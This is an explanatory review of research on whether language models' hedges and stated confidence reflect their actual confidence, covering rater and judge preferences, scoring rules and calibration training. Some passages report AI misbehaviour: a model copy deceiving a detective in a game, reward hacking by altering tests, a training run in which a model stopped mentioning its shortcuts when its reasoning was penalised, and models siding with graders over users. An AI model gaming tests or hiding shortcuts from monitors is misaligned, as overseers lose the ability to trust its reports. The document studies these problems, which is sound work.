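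At least one hedge appeared in 29.8% of the guilty copy's replies and 16.6% of the truthful copy's, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. People showed the reverse pattern, with truth-tellers using slightly more tentative words. In the game, where half the replies come from the guilty copy, a hedge raises the chance that a reply is the guilty copy's from 50% to 64%. If only one reply in 100 came from a deceptive model, a hedge would raise the chance from 1% to 1.8%. A reader who relied on hedges would also miss the 70% of the guilty copy's replies that contain none.

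The guilty copy asked the detective three times as many questions as the truthful one, which was a stronger clue than its hedges. A program that combined hedges, questions, length and ellipses picked the guilty copy in 75.6% of games, compared with 56.6% for the visitors.

The instructions could explain much of the difference. They told the guilty copy to "divert" certain questions, so its vague replies may reflect that instruction more than any general effect of deception. The guilty copy was also free to tell the truth, but the researchers labelled replies by role without checking which were false. The list of hedges includes "non ricordo" ("I don't remember"), which a guilty suspect might use as an excuse. Candussio and colleagues did not count boosters, and no other study seems to provide such a count.

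The game also shows that a model can be truthful without being candid. In one scenario, the truthful copy had shut down for an hour around the time of the crime, and it was instructed to mention this only if the detective asked about that period. It never had to lie, but it withheld a fact that a detective would want to know.

### Trained to sound sincere

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that models have a deeper problem than lying, because reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches them to sound sincere without regard to truth. In this method, human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. DeVilling claims that raters reward complete, fluent answers and penalise "I don't know", so the model learns to sound knowledgeable. For example, a model with no access to shipping records may still say that a parcel should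 arrive in three to five business days.

DeVilling draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter cares only about the effect on the audience. By this definition, the "polite liar" is a bullshitter rather than a liar. If DeVilling is right, a model's hedges and boosters mainly reflect what raters liked, so a cautious tone is no better evidence of candour than a bold one.

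The paper makes a conceptual argument without new data, and some of its claims are too strong. For example, it says that truth plays no part in the reward, but a rater who notices an error can prefer the other answer. The argument is more convincing for questions that raters can't easily check.

One of DeVilling's own examples also suggests a reply. A model reports 70% confidence in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right, but words every answer as "The answer is X". The wording misleads the reader, yet the 70% matches how often the model is right. Someone who measures the model's confidence directly can therefore detect uncertainty that the wording conceals.

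A model's wording carries a little information about whether its answer is right. Sadi and colleagues found that models' hedged answers were wrong more often than their unhedged ones, although the models may simply have learned to hedge on subjects where people hedge.

This reply supports using measured confidence as a guide to accuracy, but it doesn't establish candour. The MASK results don't establish it either. They show that a model can give the right answer in one conversation and a false one under pressure in another, but Frankfurt's bullshitter could do that too, by saying whatever suits each audience.

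### What evidence of candour would look like

Specific facts that a model volunteers are better evidence of candour, if they make it look less competent or less sure. The driver can check a claim such as "An inspector found a crack in the north pier in March". The claim is stronger evidence if the driver hadn't asked about faults, and stronger still if it undermines the answer the model has just given. Admissions about the model's own work, such as "I read only the first ten pages of the inspection report", can also count.

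Such disclosures are informative because an evasive writer would be less likely to make them. Suppose, with invented figures, that candid models mention the crack in 80% of answers and use "may" in 60%, while evasive models mention the crack in 10% and use "may" in 50%. The likelihood ratio is 8 for the crack and 1.2 for "may". If the odds of candour were even beforehand, a mention of the crack would raise the probability that the model was candid to 89%, while "may" would raise it only to 55%.

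Research on people gives this idea some support. Truth-tellers give more detail than liars, with an effect of 0.55 cited in *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021). That is about four times the effect for tentative words. Liars were also less likely to admit they couldn't remember something, by 0.42 standard deviations across five studies in the review by DePaulo and colleagues. But a language model can invent details as easily as recall them, so its details are weak evidence until someone checks them.

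A researcher could extend MASK's approach to omissions by giving a model a file with known problems. The model would first answer an ordinary question about the bridge. In a separate conversation with the same file, the researcher would then ask about each problem directly, to find out which ones the model could identify:

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{relevant problems volunteered}}{\text{relevant problems identified when asked}}$$

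If the model identified four relevant problems when asked but had volunteered only one, its disclosure rate would be 25%. A model could get a perfect score by listing every fault in the file, however trivial, so the researcher should also count irrelevant warnings. Ranking the problems by importance before reading any answers would also be sensible, because otherwise a model that volunteered only a loose handrail would score the same as one that volunteered only the crack.

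## Can training change the words without changing the confidence behind them?

Training can change how often a model hedges without changing how sure it is of its answers. If the people or models that grade its answers during training score hedged answers higher or lower, the model will learn to hedge more or less accordingly. Training often changes the model's confidence as well, so it can be hard to tell how much of a change in hedging is only a change in wording.

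### A fixed price for each hedge

Suppose a model is 60% sure that the Mill Lane bridge opened in 1931 and 95% sure that Ada Crane designed it. A grader gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then adds a fixed amount $b$ if the answer contains a hedge. If the grader dislikes hedges, $b$ is negative. For an answer with a probability $p$ of being right,

$$\text{expected score} = \begin{cases} p & \text{without a hedge} \\ p + b & \text{with a hedge} \end{cases}$$

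| | Opening date (60% sure) | Designer (95% sure) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Hedged answer, penalty of 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Hedged answer, bonus of 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.15 |

With the penalty, the plain answer scores higher in both columns, so the model does best by never hedging. With the bonus, it does best by always hedging. Its confidence makes no difference, because a hedge changes the score by the same amount at 60% and at 95%.

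Under either policy, a reader can't tell from the hedges which answer the model is less sure of. If the model hedges both, "probably" is equally likely to appear with either answer (the likelihood ratio is 1). If it hedges neither, there are no hedges to compare. But a researcher who resampled the answers would still get confidences of about 0.60 and 0.95.

This result depends on the penalty for hedging being the same whether the answer is right or wrong. If a grader penalised hedges on right answers and rewarded them on wrong ones, a model could score best by hedging only when unsure. Scoring rules that reward accurate confidence are based on this idea.

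### When training stops short of the extreme

Few models hedge always or never, partly because developers usually also penalise a model for drifting too far from the version they started with. If $\beta$ is the strength of that second penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds of hedging by the same factor for every answer:

$$\text{new odds of hedging} = \text{old odds} \times e^{b/\beta}$$

Suppose a model initially hedges 80% of the answers it is 60% sure of and 20% of the answers it is 95% sure of. The table shows what happens if training divides or multiplies the odds of hedging by ten. The likelihood ratios compare how often each wording occurs at 60% and at 95% confidence.

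| | At the start | Hedges penalised | Hedges rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged when 60% sure | 80% | 29% | 98% |
| Hedged when 95% sure | 20% | 2% | 71% |
| Likelihood ratio of a hedge | 4 | 12 | 1.4 |
| Likelihood ratio of a plain answer | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.09 |

A moderate penalty for hedging makes hedges rarer but more informative, since the model now hedges almost only when it is unsure. Plain answers become much less informative, because 71% of the model's unsure answers now have no hedge. A moderate bonus for hedging makes hedges more common but nearly meaningless, and a plain answer becomes a good sign of confidence.

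Sadi and colleagues' results resemble the "penalised" column, since a hedge was a sign of error but most errors had no hedge. That doesn't prove that graders caused this, because a model simply trained on a lot of confident text might show the same pattern.

### What human raters chose

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this kind of preference in four datasets used to train a public reward model, a program that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The datasets contain pairs of texts, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones.

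This preference is slight. A text with an expression of uncertainty was chosen about 47% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference. Expressions of certainty were also a little more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), so raters weren't rewarding boosters either and seem to have liked plain statements best.

The counts don't show whether the raters disliked the hedges themselves or were rejecting worse answers, since the models may have hedged mostly when they knew little. To test the wording more directly, the researchers gave the reward model questions about capital cities, with a phrase such as "I think it's" as the response. Plain phrases scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of uncertainty −1.86. Accuracy can't explain these gaps, because the phrases don't name a city. The slight preference in the data therefore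 seems to have become a strong one in the reward model, although reward models normally score full answers rather than fragments like these.

Zhou and colleagues also compared models from different stages of training. An early version of GPT-3 and a version trained on example answers both expressed uncertainty more often than certainty. A version trained with human feedback expressed certainty more often. They found a similar reversal between the base and chat versions of Llama 2. These models are from 2023 or earlier. The researchers didn't measure intrinsic confidence at each stage, so the comparison shows that the wording changed, but not whether confidence changed too.

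Removing hedges also affects readers. In one experiment, 25 people saw only the opening words of an AI's answer to a hard trivia question and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. So a model trained to drop its hedges will sound surer, even if it doesn't add words like "certainly".

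### How model judges mark hedged answers

Developers often use language models as graders because people are slower and more expensive. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether five such judges could ignore hedges. Each judge compared a model's answer to a question with a reference answer and decided whether it was correct. The versions of each answer differed only in their epistemic markers, such as the hedge "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", so a fair judge would give them all the same verdict.

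The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's answers, first in plain form and then with a hedge:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 53.2% → 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 32.1% → 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 14.7% → 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 8.3% → 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 17.9% → 11.4% |

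Hedging lowered the chance that Llama-3-8B would accept an answer by 47 percentage points when the answer was right and 40 when it was wrong, so the penalty was similar in both cases. With GPT-4o, the reductions were 19 and 6.5 points. A model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts would lose about 14 points by hedging an answer it was 60% sure of, and about 18 by hedging one it was 95% sure of. The penalty is a little smaller when the model is less sure, but the plain answer still scores better at both levels of confidence.

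GPT-4-turbo judged hedged answers slightly more leniently, whether they were right or wrong. The difference is small enough to be noise, but if it were real, training on GPT-4-turbo's judgements would push a model towards hedging everything.

People did much better at ignoring the hedges. Nine human judges, divided into three groups, marked 100 answers in plain, boosted or hedged form. Their accuracy was 87.3% for the plain answers and 87.0% for the hedged ones. This is compatible with the preference data, because someone checking an answer against a reference can disregard "I'm not sure, but" and might still prefer the answer without it.

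Hedging had the biggest effect when a judge compared two models' outputs. Llama-3-70B preferred the output of a stronger model (GPT-4o) to that of a weaker one (GPT-3.5-turbo) 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's output. When the same judge had a reference answer, it accepted hedged right answers only 3 percentage points less often than plain ones. Hedges may therefore lower a model's ratings most when the judge has little other evidence of quality, as with requests for advice or an essay.

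These judges date from 2023 and 2024. The larger ones were generally less affected by epistemic markers, so newer judges may well be less biased. But GPT-4o's results show that a strong model can still have a marked bias. Anyone who trains a model on a judge's verdicts can easily check for this by adding hedges to a sample of answers and seeing whether the verdicts change.

### Right-or-wrong scoring

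Even a grader that ignores wording can discourage a model from admitting doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, declining to answer is never the best choice. A model that is 60% sure of the bridge's date can expect 0.6 points for answering, and one that is only 5% sure can still expect 0.05, while declining earns nothing.

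Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", but that answer may still score lower under its rubric than a fair answer that contains an invented fact.

The argument is about declining to answer, and it applies only partly to hedges. A grader that looks only at the date gives "The bridge probably opened in 1931" the same score with or without "probably", so $b$ in the earlier formula is zero. Right-or-wrong scoring therefore gives the model no reason to match the word to its confidence. How the model uses the word will depend on other graders' preferences and on what it learned from human text.

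Vague answers lose points. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that bluffs with "September 30" when it could have written "Sometime in autumn". "In the early 1930s" may be all that a model can honestly say about the bridge, but a grader that accepts only a year will mark it wrong. The model does better by guessing "1931", which might be right.

The mathematics shows what a model should do to get the highest score, but how much of today's guessing comes from these tests is unknown. Developers use the tests mainly to compare finished models, so the tests can affect wording only if developers also train or select models with high scores in mind. They very likely do, given how prominently they publish the results.

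### When training changes the confidence as well

To show that training changed only the words, a researcher would need to measure the model's confidence before and after. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) did this for three pairs of small models. Each pair has a base model, which has learned to predict text, and a version its developer then trained to follow instructions.

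The models answered multiple-choice questions from three datasets, then gave a percentage for how likely they were to be right. The researchers compared this stated confidence with the probabilities that the model assigned to the options. They summarised those probabilities as a normalised entropy. With $M$ options of probability $p_j$,

$$H = -\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j}{\log M}$$

$H$ is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 1 if it spreads the probability evenly across the options. For four options with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, $H$ is about 0.68.

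Stated confidence rose and entropy fell in all nine comparisons, so instruction training generally made the models surer by both measures. But the balance between the two varied greatly:

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school science | 82.2% → 82.2% | 49.2% → 90.4% | 0.188 → 0.173 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, academic and professional subjects | 71.8% → 71.7% | 59.8% → 68.7% | 0.430 → 0.131 |
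| Mistral-7B, common sense | 57.4% → 69.2% | 47.9% → 92.2% | 0.736 → 0.268 |

The Llama result comes closest to a change in words alone. The model's stated confidence rose by 41 points, while its accuracy stayed the same and its entropy barely moved. Qwen's result is nearly the opposite, with a large fall in entropy and only a modest rise in stated confidence. Mistral became more accurate as well as more confident, so at least some of its extra confidence was justified.

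Instruction training worsened the calibration of the models' probabilities in all nine comparisons but improved the calibration of their stated confidence in six. Kalai and colleagues reprint an earlier example of probabilities becoming less well calibrated, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

Raising every stated confidence by a similar amount can bring the average closer to the truth without helping a reader tell the doubtful answers from the safe ones. On the science questions, Llama's base model was right 82.2% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged 49.2%, a calibration error of 33 points. After training, the error was 8.5 points. Stating 90% confidence for every answer would have done about as well, with an error of roughly 8 points.

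The study also found that, in all nine comparisons, a model's explanations for the same answer became more alike after training. If training makes a model repeat itself more, resampling will give a higher estimate of its intrinsic confidence, even if training added no knowledge. A researcher might then conclude that bolder wording reflected a real gain in certainty, when training had affected both the wording and the measure.

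Proskurina and colleagues measured stated percentages, not hedges, and a model that gives its confidence as 90% when asked may still write "probably" in ordinary prose. They also compared finished models, so their results don't show which part of the training was responsible.

### When graders penalise an admission

Google has described a case in which training changed what a model disclosed without improving its behaviour. The case involved reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to repair a program might alter the tests so that the broken program passes.

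In a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could lose points by discussing a shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61% over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

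A rough calculation shows how misleading the vocabulary had become. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26% rise in signs of hacking means it took 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The number of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by about 10%. These are only estimates, because the figures come from different measures. The problem had grown, but anyone relying on a count of hacking-related words would have thought it had shrunk by more than half.

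Google also did a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the silence. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The episode is about shortcuts rather than hedges, and Google's figures don't include the model's confidence. It is relevant because admitting a shortcut, like admitting doubt, is useful only if the model does it when it applies. Suppose a model reads only the first ten pages of a bridge inspection report and says so. If graders mark that answer down, the model could learn to read the whole report, or it could learn to leave out the admission. Leaving it out is a much smaller change, and the grader may not notice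 the difference.

### Directness and caution as house style

Developers also choose how they want their models to sound. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* that Google promised less repetition, fewer clichés and more direct answers when it released the model in October 2026. A company might make answers more direct by cutting preambles, cutting hedges or making the model more knowledgeable. A lower hedge count in the new model wouldn't show which of these had happened.

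A rule about caution can be equally misleading. Suppose a developer tells its graders to expect a hedge in every medical answer and none in answers about sport. The trained model might then write "Aspirin may thin the blood" when it is 99% confident and "Brazil won that match" when it is 60% confident. Within either subject, a reader couldn't use the hedges to tell which claims the model was surer of. A reader who used them to compare these two claims would wrongly conclude that the model was less sure about aspirin.

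There can be good reasons for such rules. Zhou and colleagues recommend that the threshold for expressing certainty should depend on how people will use the model, with a lower threshold for entertainment than for critical work. That is sensible, since a wrong answer in a quiz does little harm. But "certainly" might then correspond to 70% confidence in a quiz app and 99% in a hospital, even if both use the same model. A reader would need to know the developer's threshold to interpret the word.

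House style also makes it risky to compare different companies' models by how often they hedge. If one model hedges twice as often as another, it may be less confident, or its developer may have asked for more cautious wording. Comparing the models' intrinsic confidence on the same questions would help separate these explanations.

### Is the model gaming the measure?

The evidence doesn't show that a model that drops its hedges is hiding its doubts. Some graders have favoured unhedged wording, models trained on human feedback have expressed less uncertainty than earlier versions, and a penalty on written reasoning has reduced admissions of shortcuts. None of this requires the model to know what the grader wants. If unhedged answers score higher, training makes them more common.

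Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for describing the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Researchers could treat hedging as such a trait and study which graders and kinds of question increase or decrease it, without assuming any intention by the model.

A model would be gaming its grader deliberately if it represented what the grader favours and worded its answers accordingly. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI have looked for this kind of behaviour, though not in hedges. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes how they took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and trained each one further on invented documents. These documents said that the grader preferred one thing and someone else, such as the model's users, preferred another.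 The researchers then checked whose preferences the model followed.

In the original study, later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more with the grader. vigji repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. So reinforcement learning can make some models more inclined to please a grader, but it doesn't always.

A similar test could check whether a model deliberately games a stance measure. The researcher would give the model one of two sets of documents, one stating that its grader counts hedges as a sign of honesty and the other that its grader counts them as a sign of weakness. Both sets would add that users want hedges only when the model is unsure. The researcher would then ask factual questions without mentioning graders, count the hedges, and resample the answers to estimate the model's intrinsic confidence. If the model hedged more after reading the first set but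 was equally confident, it would be adjusting its words to suit the measure. If its hedges followed its confidence in both cases, that would be evidence against deliberate gaming, but a grader with a consistent preference could still have changed the model's wording during ordinary training.

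## Can training make hedges match confidence?

Training can bring a model's hedges much closer to its confidence, at least in answers to short factual questions. Developers can reward the model for stating a confidence that fits its answer, or train it on thousands of answers that already carry a hedge of the right strength. A reader can rely on hedges to match confidence only in a model trained this way, and researchers have mostly tested the match with the same measures they used to produce it.

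### Scoring the confidence and the answer together

Unlike a fixed bonus or penalty for each hedge, the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, depends on both the stated confidence and the outcome. Suppose a model attaches a confidence $q$ to its answer, and let $a$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is $(q-a)^2$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average penalty is

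$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the second is zero only when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating the true chance.

If a model has a 0.6 chance of being right about the opening date of the Mill Lane bridge, stating 0.6 gives an average squared-error penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24. Stating 0.9 gives 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.33. If the model has a 0.95 chance of being right about the bridge's designer, stating 0.6 gives an average penalty of 0.17, and stating 0.95 gives about 0.05. The statement with the lowest penalty differs between the two answers, whereas a fixed bonus makes the same choice best for both.

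Used alone, the Brier score has a loophole. A model could answer "1066", state a confidence of 0 and pay no penalty at all, which beats an honest 0.6 for 1931. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a point for a right answer:

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

When $q = p$, the average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. That is 0.36 for the honest answer about the date and 0 for "1066", so the model gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

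They prove that the same approach works for other scoring rules whose penalties have an upper limit. It can fail for the logarithmic rule, whose penalties have no limit. If that rule replaced the squared error, an answer with an honest confidence of 0.6 would earn 0.6 − 0.67, or −0.07, on average, while "1066" with a confidence of 0 would still earn 0.

### Reinforcement learning with a calibration reward

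Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and finally a numerical confidence score.

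They compared this with ordinary training, which rewarded only right answers, and measured calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

| | Trained task: accuracy | Trained task: calibration error | Six new datasets: accuracy | Six new datasets: calibration error |
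|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary training made calibration worse on the new datasets. Co-author Isha Puri describes models becoming "more capable and more overconfident at the same time" in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, a news article from the researchers' university. However, ordinary training reduced calibration error on the trained task from 0.53 to 0.37.

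The ordinary model seems to have stated about 100% confidence for nearly every answer, which would explain both results. A model that always stated 100% would have a calibration error equal to its error rate, and the ordinary model's error rates, 37.0% on the trained task and 46.1% on the new ones, match the calibration errors in the table. Its calibration therefore seems to have improved on the trained task only because it got more answers right. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

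A second experiment, with 15,000 maths problems, gave a similar result. On five other datasets, calibration error rose from 0.45 to 0.49 with ordinary training and fell to 0.25 with RLCR.

The reward affected calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on the new datasets rose only to 0.26. When they told the ordinary model to include one, its error fell only to 0.39. Skipping the analysis cut the average output on the trained task from 249 tokens to 113, so users who care about cost could reasonably leave it out.

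The reduction in calibration error of up to 90% reported in the MIT article was measured on the task the model was trained on. On the new datasets the error was still 0.21, slightly below the 0.24 of a separate program that the researchers had trained to score the ordinary model's answers. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. If it answered the same question with 1931 at a confidence of 0.7 in one attempt and 1934 at 0.6 in another, at least one of those confidence scores would be too high.

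RLCR trains a model to state its confidence as a number. It aims at factual calibration, since the reward depends on whether the answer is right. To get hedges that express the model's own confidence, a developer needs a different training target and a way to turn numbers into words.

### Hedges from a table

In Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (October 2025), Eikema and colleagues used a fixed table of words for expressing confidence. They based it on a review of studies in which people gave numbers to verbal probabilities.

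| Confidence | Hedge |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | impossible |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | almost impossible |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | unlikely |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | somewhat doubtful |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | possible |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | likely |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | quite likely |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | very likely |
| 0.90 to 1 | certain |

The method creates training examples in five steps:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Split it into separate claims.
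3. Estimate the model's confidence in each claim from its other sampled answers.
4. Look up the matching hedge.
5. Rewrite the answer with the hedge included.

The researchers sampled ten answers per question and relabelled them all. They skipped the second step because at least 98% of the answers made only one claim. If the model gives 1931 about three times in four and 1934 the rest of the time, most of its examples will read "It is quite likely that the bridge opened in 1931", and the rest "It is unlikely that the bridge opened in 1934". The model then trains on these sentences until it produces the hedges without resampling.

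No step requires the right answer, so the data is easy to create, but the model will also learn to call its consistent mistakes "certain".

The researchers trained three open models, two sizes of OLMo 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, on 5,654 PopQA questions and tested them on another 932 using Yona and colleagues' banded faithfulness score. With an ordinary prompt, the models scored 0.52 or 0.53 before training and 0.71 to 0.79 after it. Before training, they scored 0.55 to 0.59 when asked to hedge. A version that needed fewer resources, which put a separate sentence such as "It is likely" after the answer, scored 0.59 to 0.73.

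The larger OLMo model did almost as well on two other sets of trivia-style questions, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy fell by no more than 3.6 percentage points on any dataset. The researchers grouped its sampled answers by meaning and found that the share in each group had barely changed, so the training had changed the model's wording but had little effect on its confidence.

Creating the data for both versions took 15 hours in total, and training one model took about two and a half hours on a single high-end graphics processor. Evaluation was fairly expensive because it used GPT-5 as the judge, which cost about $25 for each model and dataset.

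The resulting answers can be strange. The larger OLMo model used "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of its PopQA answers. In such an answer, "It is impossible that the bridge opened in 1928" offers 1928 as the model's best guess, though the sentence would normally mean that the bridge didn't open then. A person with so little confidence would say "I don't know, perhaps 1928". The researchers had to tell the judge not to treat such sentences as denials, an instruction that ordinary users wouldn't have.

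### Training the number first and adding the words later

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, from June 2026, describes a two-stage method. First, a model learns to put a numerical confidence score after each sentence. Then another model replaces the scores with hedges.

The main reward in the first stage again uses squared error. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $g$ is the intrinsic confidence estimated from repeated answers, each sentence earns

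$$1 - (c-g)^2$$

With $g = 0.75$ for the bridge's date, stating a confidence of 0.75 earns a reward of 1, and stating 0.95 earns 0.96. Because the target is the model's own consistency, this term rewards faithful calibration rather than the factual calibration that RLCR rewards. Smaller rewards encourage right answers and factual calibration, and others enforce the output format.

The "metacognitive" part is a prediction that the model makes about itself. After each response, it estimates how well its stated confidence matches its intrinsic confidence. The researchers compare that estimate, $F_{\text{pred}}$, with $F_{\text{gold}}$, the share of sentences in which the two figures are within 0.1 of each other:

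$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

If a response is more faithful than the model's average for that question, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by $1 + Z$. If half the sentences in such a response are within 0.1, a correct prediction of 0.5 doubles the signal, and an overconfident prediction of 1 multiplies it by 1.75.

For the second stage, the researchers sorted human-rated hedges into confidence bands 0.05 wide. The rewriter, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, receives the answer and 20 hedges from the right band, and chooses one that suits the sentence and the audience. The developer can therefore change the style without repeating the expensive training.

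They tested four small models on ten datasets, from trivia to competition mathematics. Their version of the faithfulness score covers only the range of confidence that a model actually shows. These are the averages for the two largest models:

| | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, asked to hedge | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Numbers, without the metacognitive part | 0.77 | 0.51 |
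| Numbers, full method | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Hedges, after rewriting | 0.82 | 0.83 |

By the same measure, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70 with a prompt designed to improve their hedging.

The researchers report that metacognitive feedback improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. The 63% gain was in Qwen3-8B, which standard reinforcement learning had made slightly worse than the original model. The gain was 0.07 in each of the other three models, which is useful but much smaller.

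They also emphasise that the method works on ten kinds of task after training on PopQA alone. But the models had already practised stating confidence on all ten, because an earlier stage, meant to teach the output format, used 200 examples from each task with measured confidence figures attached. Without that stage, Qwen3-8B's average falls to about 0.69, though Llama's changes much less.

Each training run needed six graphics processors, and the finished system must call a second model for every answer. But when three graduate students compared 120 sets of answers with the output of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, they preferred the rewritten answers for naturalness 98% of the time (counting ties as half). The students judged style and helpfulness, and were not asked to infer the model's confidence from the hedges.

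### Starting from human ratings

Some of the rewriter's hedges came from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025). The study began with four models writing answers to 200 questions at five levels of confidence. Paid online workers then rated how confident 10,000 of the answers sounded, from 0 to 100, with five ratings for each.

The researchers kept only about a quarter of the 50,000 ratings. For each level, they identified workers who had followed the instructions reliably, and discarded any rating more than one standard deviation from those workers' average. This removes careless answers, but also genuine disagreement about what a hedge means. The researchers acknowledge that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably be read as either 30% or 70%, and suggest recording the whole spread of interpretations, as the Beta-distribution lexicon tries to do.

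They trained a small program on the discarded expressions to convert a sentence into a confidence figure. On the retained expressions, its typical error was about 7 points out of 100, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 using an earlier study's prompt. The program scored a full set of test answers in just over a second for almost nothing, while GPT-5 took more than ten minutes and cost about $3. The filtering probably made the test easier for both, since it kept the expressions people agreed on most.

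The researchers used this program to measure how well hedges matched accuracy. Asking models to hedge when uncertain sometimes helped a lot. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, this reduced Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 0.54 to 0.20, but GPT-5's stayed at 0.47.

They then tried to make Qwen3-8B hedge without being asked. They sampled ten answers to each of the 200 questions, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and assigned each question to one of the five levels. The more powerful models wrote the target sentences, 40 per question and 8,000 in all. Training needed only two consumer graphics cards.

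In this table, "ranking" is the chance that a right answer sounds more confident than a wrong one, with 0.5 equal to guessing:

| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA: calibration error | SimpleQA: ranking | NQ-Open: calibration error | NQ-Open: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.778 | 0.479 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| Asked to hedge | 0.715 | 0.663 | 0.407 | 0.565 |
| After training, ordinary prompt | 0.755 | 0.577 | 0.284 | 0.733 |

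Training clearly helped on NQ-Open, which consists of real search queries. On SimpleQA, asking the model to hedge worked better than training. The ranking score counts a refusal as zero confidence, so some of the improvement may come from the model declining to answer more often.

The training data also have a weakness that Faithful Uncertainty Tuning avoids. The prompt for the target sentences supplied the correct answer to each question and asked for that answer at every level of confidence. If Qwen kept hesitating between 1934 and 1936 when the bridge had opened in 1931, it would be trained to answer that 1931 was possible. It would learn to hedge a correct date it had never produced because it was unsure about two wrong ones.

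### Reading a hedge back through its table

If a developer publishes the table behind a model's hedges, readers can use it to look up the confidence each hedge stands for. In a model trained with the table above, "quite likely" should mean an intrinsic confidence between 0.70 and 0.80. Readers can infer far less from the same phrase in an ordinary chatbot's answer.

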